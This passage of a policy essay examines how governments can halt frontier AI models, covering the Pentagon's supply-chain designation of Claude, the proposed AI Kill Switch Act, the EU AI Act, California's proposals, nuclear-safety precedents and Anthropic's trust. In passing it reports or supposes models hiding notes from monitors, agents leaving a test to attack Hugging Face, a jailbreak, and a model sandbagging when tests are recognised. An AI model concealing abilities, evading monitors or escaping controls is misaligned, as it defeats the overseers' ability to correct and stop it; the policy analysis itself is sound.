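The department couldn't retrain Claude, because Anthropic has the weights and the people who know how it was trained, so it used its control over purchasing instead. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply chain risk, which had never happened to an American company before. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days and could also bar its contractors from using them. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic claims to have lost billions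 of dollars of business, though no court has confirmed the figure.

The designation relied on two statutes, and two courts have reached opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the version issued under a law about "adversaries" who might compromise military systems. The judge also found unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeal court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other version by two votes to one. Its statute covers tampering by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, so the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority also thought that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, not its public statements,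 had prompted the exclusion.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeal court asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable and, because national security was at stake, resolved ambiguity in the law in the government's favour. The judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the model after delivery, but the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. By that reasoning, a developer's ordinary ability to retrain its model, or a safety measure that makes the model refuse some requests, can count as a risk to a government that relies on the model.

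Fried defends the department's underlying concern. If a supplier is allowed to suspend service in a crisis based on its own reading of terms such as "autonomous weapon", it has power over military decisions that democracies normally leave to elected leaders and commanders. If each supplier set different limits, the department would also find it hard to know in advance which operations its software would support. This is a serious argument for refusing to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. It doesn't by itself justify barring the department's contractors from using Claude, which made it more damaging for Anthropic to refuse the department's demands.

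The case is still open. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeal court to rehear it, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

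### Writing the power down

The June order persuaded people on both sides that Congress should decide when the government may stop a model. Even Anthropic, which objected to the order, supported a power to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Drafters in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento have each tried to write such a power.

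The most detailed American text is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Companies would have to maintain the ability to stop such a system and would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days.

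After an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order measures in proportion to the danger, from suspending particular accounts to a complete shutdown. An incident occurs when a model sabotages an instruction to shut it down or hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring system. It also occurs when a model's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage, or when a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

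A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and could go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, about 15 times the daily revenue from a model that earns $500 million a year. A model that earned $10 billion a year would bring in about $27 million a day, more than the fine, though the government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

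The hidden notes would probably qualify as a loss-of-control scenario, or as concealment if they evaded a monitor. The Fable 5 jailbreak would not qualify, because people bypassed the safeguards and the model concealed nothing. So the main federal bill on emergency shutdowns would not have authorised the best-known federal shutdown.

The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face either. Its definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents began their attack during a test. Anadolu Agency concludes that the attack served as a warning and would not necessarily have triggered the law. Lawyers could argue that it would have, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because without it, every test that provoked a model into misbehaving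 would count as an incident. But it leaves a gap, because escapes have begun during tests.

The bill also applies only after an incident, so an agency that learned beforehand that a model could help design a biological weapon would have to wait or find another law. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues that officials are unlikely to be able to use such a law in time, and that companies may do no more than meet the government's minimum standard. His doubt about speed has some force for an attack that lasts hours, but less for a model that hides notes for weeks.

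In late November the bill was still in committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants it passed before the current Congress ends. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, has a different route to an emergency order. Licensed outside verifiers would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the government within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). Officials could then act before any harm occurs, on evidence from someone other than the developer.

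Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it. Where it considers this "necessary and appropriate", it can ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, it can hold a dialogue with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding, which is a formal version of the bargaining in June.

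"Necessary and appropriate" resembles the wording of the American nuclear law and comes closer to a residual right than anything in the Kill Switch Act. But the Commission can take a model off only the European market, and the developer can go on using the same weights to serve customers elsewhere. The EU AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, so the Commission may have no power over a model that only its developer's staff use.

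California's proposal is the newest. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement in 2024, but Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that he revived the idea in September. State officials published their recommendations in November. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state could order an immediate halt if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The developer would have to obey the order while a court reviewed it, but could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.

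Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that the developer would remain responsible for containing a fault, and that the state would intervene only if the company could not or would not. Developers would also have to rehearse a halt with the cloud companies that run their models. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a further power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. This would cover work inside the company that the European rules probably miss. The proposals will not bind anyone until the legislature acts. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with legislators to pass them, but Congress may limit what states can require of AI developers.

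| | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act | California proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late November 2026 | In a House committee | In force since 2 August | Recommendations only |
| What allows a halt order | A listed incident that has already happened | The Commission's view that a measure is necessary and appropriate | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or loss of control |
| The hidden notes | Probably covered | Possibly, after an evaluation | Probably not, unless they pointed to something much worse |
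| The Fable 5 jailbreak | Not covered | Possibly, if it created a serious risk | Only if catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic would not act |

Of the three texts, the European one leaves officials the most discretion, which also makes a European halt the hardest to predict.

### Davis-Besse

A regulator with a wide and undisputed power may still decline to use it. In 2001, cracks turned up at some American reactors in the metal tubes through which control rods pass into the reactor vessel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the operators of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until its next refueling shutdown, at the end of March 2002.

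The commission's staff drafted an order to shut the plant down by 31 December, but the commission never issued it. The staff instead agreed with FirstEnergy on a shutdown date of 16 February, with some extra precautions until then. When the plant stopped, workers found cracked tubes. In March they also found a hole nobody had been looking for, where acid from a leak had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the high-pressure water there. Nobody was hurt, but the plant stayed shut for two years.

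The commission's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the staff had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. In his view, they had in effect demanded proof of danger before ordering a shutdown, when the law required only a lack of reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The chairman disputed this. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary later admitted that employees had given the regulator false information about past inspections, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million.

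The commission would have lost no revenue by stopping Davis-Besse, but according to the inspector general, its staff weighed the company's loss as if it were partly their own. That can happen to any agency that deals with the same few firms for years, and very few firms develop frontier AI. The staff were worried about cracks, and nobody had identified the hole. A December shutdown over the cracks would still have uncovered it weeks earlier. A regulator that must prove the specific danger before ordering a shutdown will miss cases like this one.

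One case can't show how often regulators fail in this way, and the same commission has ordered other plants to shut down. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep on duty. Commerce showed the opposite tendency in its June order, acting within days on evidence that its own testing body may not have found alarming. Davis-Besse's regulator had a long relationship with the company and would have had to defend its draft order in public, while Commerce had a poor relationship with Anthropic and used a private letter.

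### What officials know, and what they want

A government depends on others for information about a model. In June the government relied on Amazon, and at Davis-Besse it relied on an operator whose staff gave false answers. Giving government testers early access to models helps, but Anthropic promised access through a negotiation, and other developers can refuse. The European power to demand access is more reliable. California's verifiers would give the state their unredacted findings. Officials also need the skill to understand this information, and developers are competing for the people who have it.

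The developer's staff would carry out the order, because the Kill Switch Act would not give officials access to companies' servers, as Anadolu Agency notes. In June, Anthropic disabled two models within hours of a letter it thought unjustified. A company has little choice when its offices, bank accounts and executives are within the government's reach. Foreign developers and people running published weights are outside that reach, and California's report concedes that models already on independent servers would be hard to disable. It is harder to make a developer change a model than shut it down. The Pentagon had more leverage than almost any customer and still could not get Anthropic to remove two limits.

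Officials take more of a model's harm into account than its developer does, because the people harmed include voters. But governments have other interests in these models. An army that uses one will not want it switched off, and a government that fears China will weigh the risk of falling behind. Governments may give little weight to harm abroad. An administration may also gain from punishing a company that has opposed it, which is easier when it can act quickly by private letter. The same officials can therefore be too slow to stop a developer they favour and too quick to stop one they dislike.

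A government's order lasts as long as the government wants it to and the courts allow. The D.C. Circuit's deference to Hegseth suggests that judges would be slow to overturn a halt justified by national security. That makes the power more credible against a company that hopes to wait it out, but it also removes much of the protection against a halt ordered on a pretext. Elections add a different kind of uncertainty. One administration introduced export controls on model weights, and the next dropped them in May 2025. A year later, the same administration that dropped them used export controls to shut off two models in an evening.

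## A government that owns the developer

When the Commerce Department wanted Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, it had to find a law that allowed the order, and it used an export law. If the government had owned Anthropic, officials could have told the staff to turn the model off. As the owner, the state would hold the residual control right, so it could act without a statute on the hidden notes or anything else nobody had foreseen. It would also have the weights, the computing power and the people who know how the model was trained, so it could retrain the model, which the Pentagon could not make Anthropic do.

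Ownership also removes most of the outsiders who could force the state to stop. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial reactors, but it did not regulate the reactors in which the Department of Energy made material for nuclear weapons. The state can also exempt itself from some general laws. In 1990 two environmental groups threatened to sue if the department ran one of these reactors without the cooling tower it needed to comply with the Clean Water Act. They allowed that the president could exempt the reactor on national security grounds, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1990), a report by Congress's auditors.

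A state can get this kind of control without buying a developer. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks what precautions the United States should take if it brought the most advanced AI development into one project under its direct control. She takes no position on whether it should. She notes that under the Defense Production Act the government might compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the supply of computing power, so that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. How far the act would allow this is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

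### Why the state might be the right owner

Grossman and Hart's theory usually favours leaving the weights with the developer, because the developer's investment matters most. Besley and Ghatak (2001), in *Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, reach a different answer for public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay or take part. In their example, a government can spend 2 to improve a school. The improvement is worth 1 to the government and 5 to a charity that cares a great deal about the children but can't do the work itself. The total value of 6 exceeds the cost, so the work is worth doing, but nobody can write a contract that defines a better school.

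Suppose the government owns the school. Once it has made the improvement, it will go ahead with or without the charity's money, because 1 is better than nothing, so the charity gets its 5 for free. The government would spend 2 to get 1, so it doesn't start. If the charity owns the school, it can't finish the project without the government, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. They split the 6 equally, so the government gets 3 for its 2 and does the work. The charity should therefore own the school even though it contributes no work.

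The general result follows from the bargaining rule that Grossman and Hart use. Let $B$ be the benefit if the talks fail and the owner carries on alone, and let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be how much each party values a unit of that benefit. Both enjoy it, whoever the owner is, so party 1 receives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 - \theta_2)B.$$

If party 1 cares more, it gains from anything that raises $B$. Its own work raises $B$ most when it is the owner, because nobody can then shut it out. Whatever party 2 adds to $B$ strengthens party 1, so party 2 works harder when its contribution would be lost in a dispute, which happens when it is not the owner. Both therefore invest most when the party that cares more is the owner.

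A method for detecting hidden behaviour in models might be worth 1 to the developer and 5 to the public, and cost the developer between 1 and 3 to build. If the developer owns the weights, it will use any method it builds, so the public has no need to pay and the developer never builds it. If the state owns the weights but needs the developer's engineers to apply the method, the developer gets 3 and does the work. By this argument, the state should own the model even if it knows much less about AI. Besley and Ghatak extend the idea to harm. When two towns share a lake, the town that suffers more from dirty water should control the lake. Most of the people a dangerous model could hurt are outside the company, which favours state control, although many are also outside the country and no single government represents them.

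The result depends heavily on its assumptions. *Incomplete Contracts and Optimal Ownership of Public Goods* (Schmitz) shows that it relies on an equal split in bargaining. *Optimal Ownership of Public Goods under Asymmetric Information* (Schmitz 2021) finds that when the parties have private information, the better investor can be the best owner even if the other side values the good more. That describes a developer and a government fairly well. By contrast, *Optimal ownership of public goods in the presence of transaction costs* (Müller and Schmitz 2017) finds that if it is costly just to start negotiating, the government can be the best owner even when it cares less. Besley and Ghatak's result also requires that ownership not change after the investment is made. Once the work is done, the charity would rather hand the school back and enjoy its 5 for free than pay and keep 3, and a government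 that foresees this won't invest. A state would likewise have to convince engineers that it would not return the weights once they had made the model safer.

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, compare a public agency with a private contractor. The contractor cuts costs too much because the government bears any loss of quality that the contract doesn't rule out. A public employee needs permission to cut costs but gets little reward for improvements, so he makes fewer of them. Public provision is better when cost-cutting does a lot of damage and improvements matter little. With frontier models, skipped safety work could do enormous damage, but improvements matter too. Shleifer argues in *State Versus Private Ownership* (1998) that private ownership is generally better when the incentive to innovate must be strong, and that contracts and regulation can meet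 many social goals. Hart and colleagues similarly favour private weapons makers because a government can specify how a weapon must perform, but nobody can yet do the same for a model's safety.

Their discussion of armed forces bears more directly on halting a model. If a private company held a country's nuclear weapons, the government would have to wait for a clear breach of contract before stepping in, which might be too late, whereas it can dismiss a general on suspicion alone. A state that owned the developer could similarly stop a model, or remove its managers, without proof of wrongdoing.

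### Investing is not the same as stopping

Both formal models are about investment and, like Grossman and Hart's, assume that the parties end up agreeing on the best course, so no owner keeps a harmful project going because stopping it would be awkward. Besley and Ghatak's basic model also assumes that both parties want the project and differ only in how much, whereas the question of halting a project usually arises because somebody thinks it does more harm than good. The extension of their model closest to this situation lets the owner choose a design that the other party dislikes, as when a religious charity runs a school. If the parties' tastes differ enough, the party that cares more may no longer be the best owner.

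The phrase "cares more about the project" is also ambiguous when the project is a frontier model. Officials who fear a rival may value the model's military power more than anyone else. Under the theory, they could then be the right owners of the weights because they have the most to gain from building the model, but that is a poor reason to expect them to switch it off. Besley and Ghatak warn that a government may not be pursuing the public's welfare. Hart and colleagues add that politicians may keep a service in public hands to reward workers who vote for them. A long halt would threaten those workers' jobs.

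The argument about generals fits a halt decision better, because it concerns the freedom to act early on weak evidence. But that freedom protects the state only from disloyal subordinates, and doesn't help if the president wants the programme to continue.

### An owner that judges its own programme

An agency that has promised results to a president has reason to interpret ambiguous evidence favourably. Company managers have the same incentive, but a regulator may be able to overrule them, whereas the agency may answer only to the president who wanted the programme.

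Hastings-Woodhouse's main proposal is that Congress create a Board of civilian technical experts with binding power over the training and internal use of new models. Before each major stage, the engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. A supermajority of the Board would have to accept it. The Board would have more power than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American weapons plants and whose recommendations the Energy Department must answer but may reject. She would also keep the team that estimates the risk separate from the people who manage it.

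The Board would rule on technical safety and leave strategy to others. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that the two are hard to separate, because fear of falling behind can lead members to accept more risk. The Board's independence would also depend on that of its members. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose appointment rules she offers as a model.

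Secrecy makes it harder for anyone else to correct the agency. Reporters, customers and outside researchers helped expose what AI companies did in 2026, and a classified programme would have few such observers. In 1988 two congressional committees disclosed that the Savannah River weapons plant had kept reactor accidents secret for up to 31 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Discloses Accident History at Nuclear Plant*. The Department of Energy, which owned the plant, said it had not known about them either.

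Hastings-Woodhouse proposes replacing outside critics with protected critics inside the programme. Staff could file a formal dissent that a panel would have to resolve, and a representative would speak for anyone who wished to stay anonymous. She would also widen whistleblower law, which now protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger". An engineer could rarely establish such a danger from a model's odd behaviour alone. These measures would probably help, but only people the programme had admitted could use them, and few of them could take a rejected complaint to the public.

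A government that fears losing a war to a rival state may spend much more to stay ahead than a company that fears losing customers. But a single national project would end the race among domestic companies, which Anthropic gave as one reason for weakening its pledge, and one set of thresholds could apply to all of them. A government can also offer to stop if its rival does, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national laboratory to develop ways of checking that both sides comply. The pressure to stay ahead will remain until such checks exist and the rival accepts them.

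### Savannah River, 1988

In the summer of 1988 the Department of Energy owned three reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina, which the chemical company DuPont ran. They made tritium, a gas that increases the power of nuclear warheads. On 7 August DuPont's operators began restarting one of them, the P reactor, after a four-month stoppage. The chain reaction began with the control rods far from their predicted position. The discrepancy was about one and a half times the largest on record, but the operators carried on without telling DuPont's management or the department. They could not hold the power steady, and they shut the reactor down on 9 August.

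According to *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-reactor at Savannah River* (Peach, 1988), testimony to Congress from its auditors, DuPont explained that its calculation had ignored how tritium decays while a reactor stands idle. The local office of the reactor's owner, the Department of Energy, approved another start the same day. Nobody had checked DuPont's analysis, and the head of the office's safety branch said that his staff lacked the expertise to do so. The office did not invite the department's own safety representatives at the plant to the meeting, and the chairman of the department's advisory committee on nuclear safety heard about the problem from a newspaper reporter.

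The department's safety staff at headquarters then sent a team, which on 15 August joined the representatives at the plant in recommending a shutdown. Two days later the local office sent DuPont a list of concerns to answer within 48 hours. DuPont proposed shutting the reactor down and the office agreed, although GAO's summary (1988) says the department ordered the shutdown. By Peach's account the reactor had never been out of control. The physics publisher AIP printed a more alarming version, in which operators raised the power during an unexpected surge. In both versions, the department stopped the reactor within days because its operators had kept running it without understanding its behaviour. At Davis-Besse, an independent regulator with stronger legal powers waited for better evidence.

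The department also had the power to restart the reactors, and wanted to. In October 1988 it ordered one of the others, the K reactor, to start up in December, while assuring the public that there was enough tritium for existing weapons (the Los Angeles Times's *Steps for ‘Rectifying Past Sins’ to Delay Restart of A-Plant*). The restart was delayed, and DuPont left. The new operator, Westinghouse, listed 226 tasks for the K reactor alone. In 1989 Westinghouse discovered that somebody had disabled a safety alarm because it was annoying, and the department's investigation found that five other people had known. In 1991 the department gave up on the P reactor, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1991). The K reactor ran briefly in 1992. The department had spent about $1.5 billion repairing and modernising it by March 1993, when the energy secretary put it on standby and at least 1,200 jobs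 were lost (The Washington Post's *Savannah River Reactor to Stay Shut* (1993)).

So the United States did stop a programme that its armed forces depended on, but it had enough tritium in stock. By the time it gave up on restarting, the Soviet Union had collapsed and the United States was dismantling warheads. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a state would do if it thought its rival was catching up.

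### The virus research pause and Challenger

In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals. Government laboratories had recently mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and scientists outside the government had campaigned publicly against the experiments, which they could do because researchers published such work. The pause affected about 20 projects, and the National Institutes of Health, the main funder, later exempted around half of them.

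The government controlled its own funding but did not own most of the laboratories, and it could only ask researchers with other funding to stop. It also relied on grantees for information. In 2016 NIH accepted one grantee's argument that its bat coronavirus work fell outside the pause, on condition that the work stop if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after public reviews, and a government panel then began vetting the riskiest proposals in private. In early 2019 journalists found that the panel had cleared two bird flu projects without announcing it. The government gave up little by halting the work, since few projects were involved and no rival power was racing to finish the same experiments.

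NASA owned the shuttle Challenger and decided when to launch it, though private contractors built much of it. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching the next morning because cold might stop rubber seals in the rockets from closing. They had no experience of a launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and the forecast was far colder. NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The senior NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people on board died.

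In 1985 NASA formally listed the space shuttle's booster seals as a reason not to launch. This should have prompted a discussion among its senior officials, but one of its managers waived the restriction before every flight from then until the Challenger accident. A presidential commission investigated the accident, but NASA itself resumed flights in September 1988.

Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff stop a training run at once, through one designated colleague, with senior approval needed only to extend the pause. A similar right would probably have saved Challenger, where engineers saw the danger but lacked the rank to act on it. At Savannah River, the people in the control room did not recognise how serious the discrepancy was, so they would not have used such a right. Inspectors with their own expertise were more useful there.

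### A model that hides what it can do

Suppose a state laboratory is training a model under these rules, and intelligence agencies think the nearest rival state is six months behind. An engineer notices that the model does worse on cyberattack tasks when the instructions look like a test. The model may be concealing its abilities, or the tests may be faulty. The engineer stops the run, and her team reports to the project's compliance and risk staff within an hour.

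The question then goes to the Board, which needs a safety case before it can allow training to resume. The engineers can't rely on test results, because the model may be faking them. Retraining could make the problem worse, because penalising visible signs of faking may teach the model to hide them better. Under the rules, the model stays off until somebody finds another kind of evidence that it is safe.

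The president may not be willing to accept a long pause. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the model, if left running, causes a loss of $1 trillion. If stopping it avoids 80 percent of that loss, the expected benefit is $40 billion, and if the president counts only 80 percent of that benefit, he values stopping at $32 billion. Suppose also that each lost month of the lead costs him $5 billion, and losing all of it costs $60 billion. He will then accept a three-month pause, which costs $15 billion, but not a six-month pause that loses the whole lead.

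Suppose the agencies think it equally likely that the rival is only two months behind. A three-month pause would then cost either $15 billion or $60 billion, an average of $37.5 billion, so the president would reject it although nothing about the model has changed. These figures are invented, but real estimates of a rival's progress can be badly wrong. In the late 1950s, American officials feared a nonexistent Soviet lead in long-range missiles. The president could also tell the rival what the engineer found, since the rival's models may have the same fault, but the rival might suspect a trick.

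A state that owned the developer would be better placed than any other holder to carry out a halt. It would control the computers, no outside company would have copies to withdraw, and the engineers could retrain the model if they were willing to stay. The state would have a legal right to all the information, but the Department of Energy had the same right at Savannah River and it was not enough to keep the department fully informed. Permanent inspectors who report outside the programme would reduce this problem if managers could not leave them out of meetings.

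A state has reason to care about harm to its own citizens, so it might well stop a model for a few weeks. It becomes more likely to fail to stop a model when it should as a rival gets closer. Halts for reasons other than safety would also be harder to detect. If the state withdrew a model from a hospital or an ally as punishment, there would be no private developer to object publicly, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

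An owner can also lift its own halt, as the Energy Department did within hours on 9 August 1988. A halt is more likely to last if Congress has given a body outside the programme the power to refuse a restart. The president and Congress could still replace its members or change the law, and in a secret programme the public might not find out.

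## A trust that chooses the company's directors

A president who controls a model may keep it running because a rival state is close behind, and a chief executive may do so because customers pay for it. Both motives are weaker in someone who owns no shares in the developer and has no responsibility for national defence. Anthropic has tried a version of this idea since 2023, through a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trust now chooses most of the company's directors.

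### The strict central banker

Economists worked out a case for appointing such people while studying inflation. Workers and employers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. Once wages are fixed, the government can push inflation above that level, which makes labour cheaper and raises employment for a while. Workers who foresee this ask for higher wages at the start, so the country gets more inflation and no extra jobs. The government would do better to keep a promise of low inflation, but as with Kydland and Prescott's flood plain, nobody believes it will.

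Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed giving the decision to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In a simplified version of his model, employment differs from its normal level by $y = \pi - \pi^e + u$. Here $\pi$ is inflation, $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expected, and $u$ is a shock that nobody foresaw when wages were set. The public would like employment to be $k$ above normal, and its loss is $(y-k)^2 + \pi^2$. The banker minimises the same loss but multiplies the inflation term by $w$. If workers guess her policy correctly on average, the outcome is

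$$\pi = \frac{k}{w} - \frac{u}{1+w}, \qquad y = \frac{w}{1+w}\,u.$$

The term $k/w$ is the average inflation that people suffer because they don't believe the promise. A stricter banker, with a higher $w$, reduces this inflation but does less to protect jobs from shocks. Suppose $k$ is 2 and the shock is equally likely to add or subtract 3.

| Weight the banker puts on inflation | Average inflation | Fall in employment after a bad shock | Public's average loss |
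|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the same as the public | 2 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 11.6 |

Rogoff's general result is that the public does best with a central banker who is stricter on inflation than the public is, but not infinitely strict. Some evidence suggests that independence works. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation between 1955 and 1988 and no worse growth. Inflation may have been lower partly because countries that already disliked it were more likely to make their central banks independent.

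Unlike Rogoff's banker, who cares more than other people about the harm, a trustee may care no more than a director does but loses less by preventing it. The holder in the earlier example weighed $0.5 billion of harm against a cost of $3 billion. It would stop the model if stopping cost it only $0.2 billion, perhaps in damage to its reputation. Rogoff's warning about excessive strictness still applies, because someone who loses nothing when hospitals go without a model may stop it too readily.

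Central bankers set interest rates themselves, several times a year, and the public sees inflation figures every month. Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and is now one of Anthropic's trustees, has much less direct control over Claude than he had over interest rates.

### The trust's share and the founders' share

When it announced the trust in 2023, Anthropic explained that only stockholders can normally elect, remove or sue directors, which pushes directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. Public benefit status reduces that pressure but leaves directors answerable only to stockholders. Anthropic therefore created the trust to be "a different kind of stockholder".

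The trust holds a single share, known as Class T. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, the share generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. It carries no right to profits and no vote on other matters. The trust elects four of the seven directors, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported from an early copy of the filing.

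Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and now elect their own successors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the trust's rules as the company's outside lawyers, describe them in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive before appointing anyone. Most trusts exist to benefit named people, but this one has the same purpose as the company: developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic balances that purpose with profit and with the interests of people it affects. Besides Bernanke, the trustees include Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's supreme court whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January.

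Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors, through a single Class F share held by their company, Founder LLC. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that if they cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the public shareholders' vote. The founders' special power starts to expire once two or fewer of them or their successors remain. Other employees receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few specified matters.

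This structure now governs a listed company. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company warned buyers that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from theirs, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

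The trust has no disclosed power to order a halt. Anthropic states in the prospectus that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, and NDTV Profit reports that they cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. That power is mostly indirect, since the four directors the trust elects can vote a decision down. The trustees have a direct say only when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing. Anthropic's safety policy requires their approval in that case, but the board can amend the policy.

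The board also has a two-member safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). A committee like this could examine a worrying model without waiting for the other directors. Under Delaware law, the full board gives the committee its powers and can take them back.

### Who can change the trust or enforce its rules

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make important changes to the trust or its rights. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can make a change without the trustees' consent, which the lawyers call a failsafe.

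The supermajority required for this grows as the trust's power does. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the figures in 2023. The trust agreement was still unpublished on 7 October 2026, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, urged the company to release it. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation then let nobody convert the trust's share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. From this, loops inferred that any way of overriding the trust must be in the trust agreement.

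*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's close reading of the prospectus, reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Since the founders have 50.1 percent of the general vote, outside investors would presumably need their support to do the same. The trust therefore looks fairly safe from investors who want faster sales, but it is less safe from a popular chief executive, whom it would oppose in a disputed halt. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the employees sided with the chief executive against the board.

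A power to overrule the trust isn't necessarily a flaw. Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, extended Rogoff's model by letting the government overrule the central banker if it accepts a penalty for doing so. The banker then follows her own judgement in ordinary times and gives way when a shock is so large that the government would otherwise overrule her. The public does better this way than with a banker whom nobody can overrule. For a trust, however, the equivalent of an extreme shock would be a long shutdown of the company's main product, so the trustees would give way in the kind of case for which Anthropic created them.

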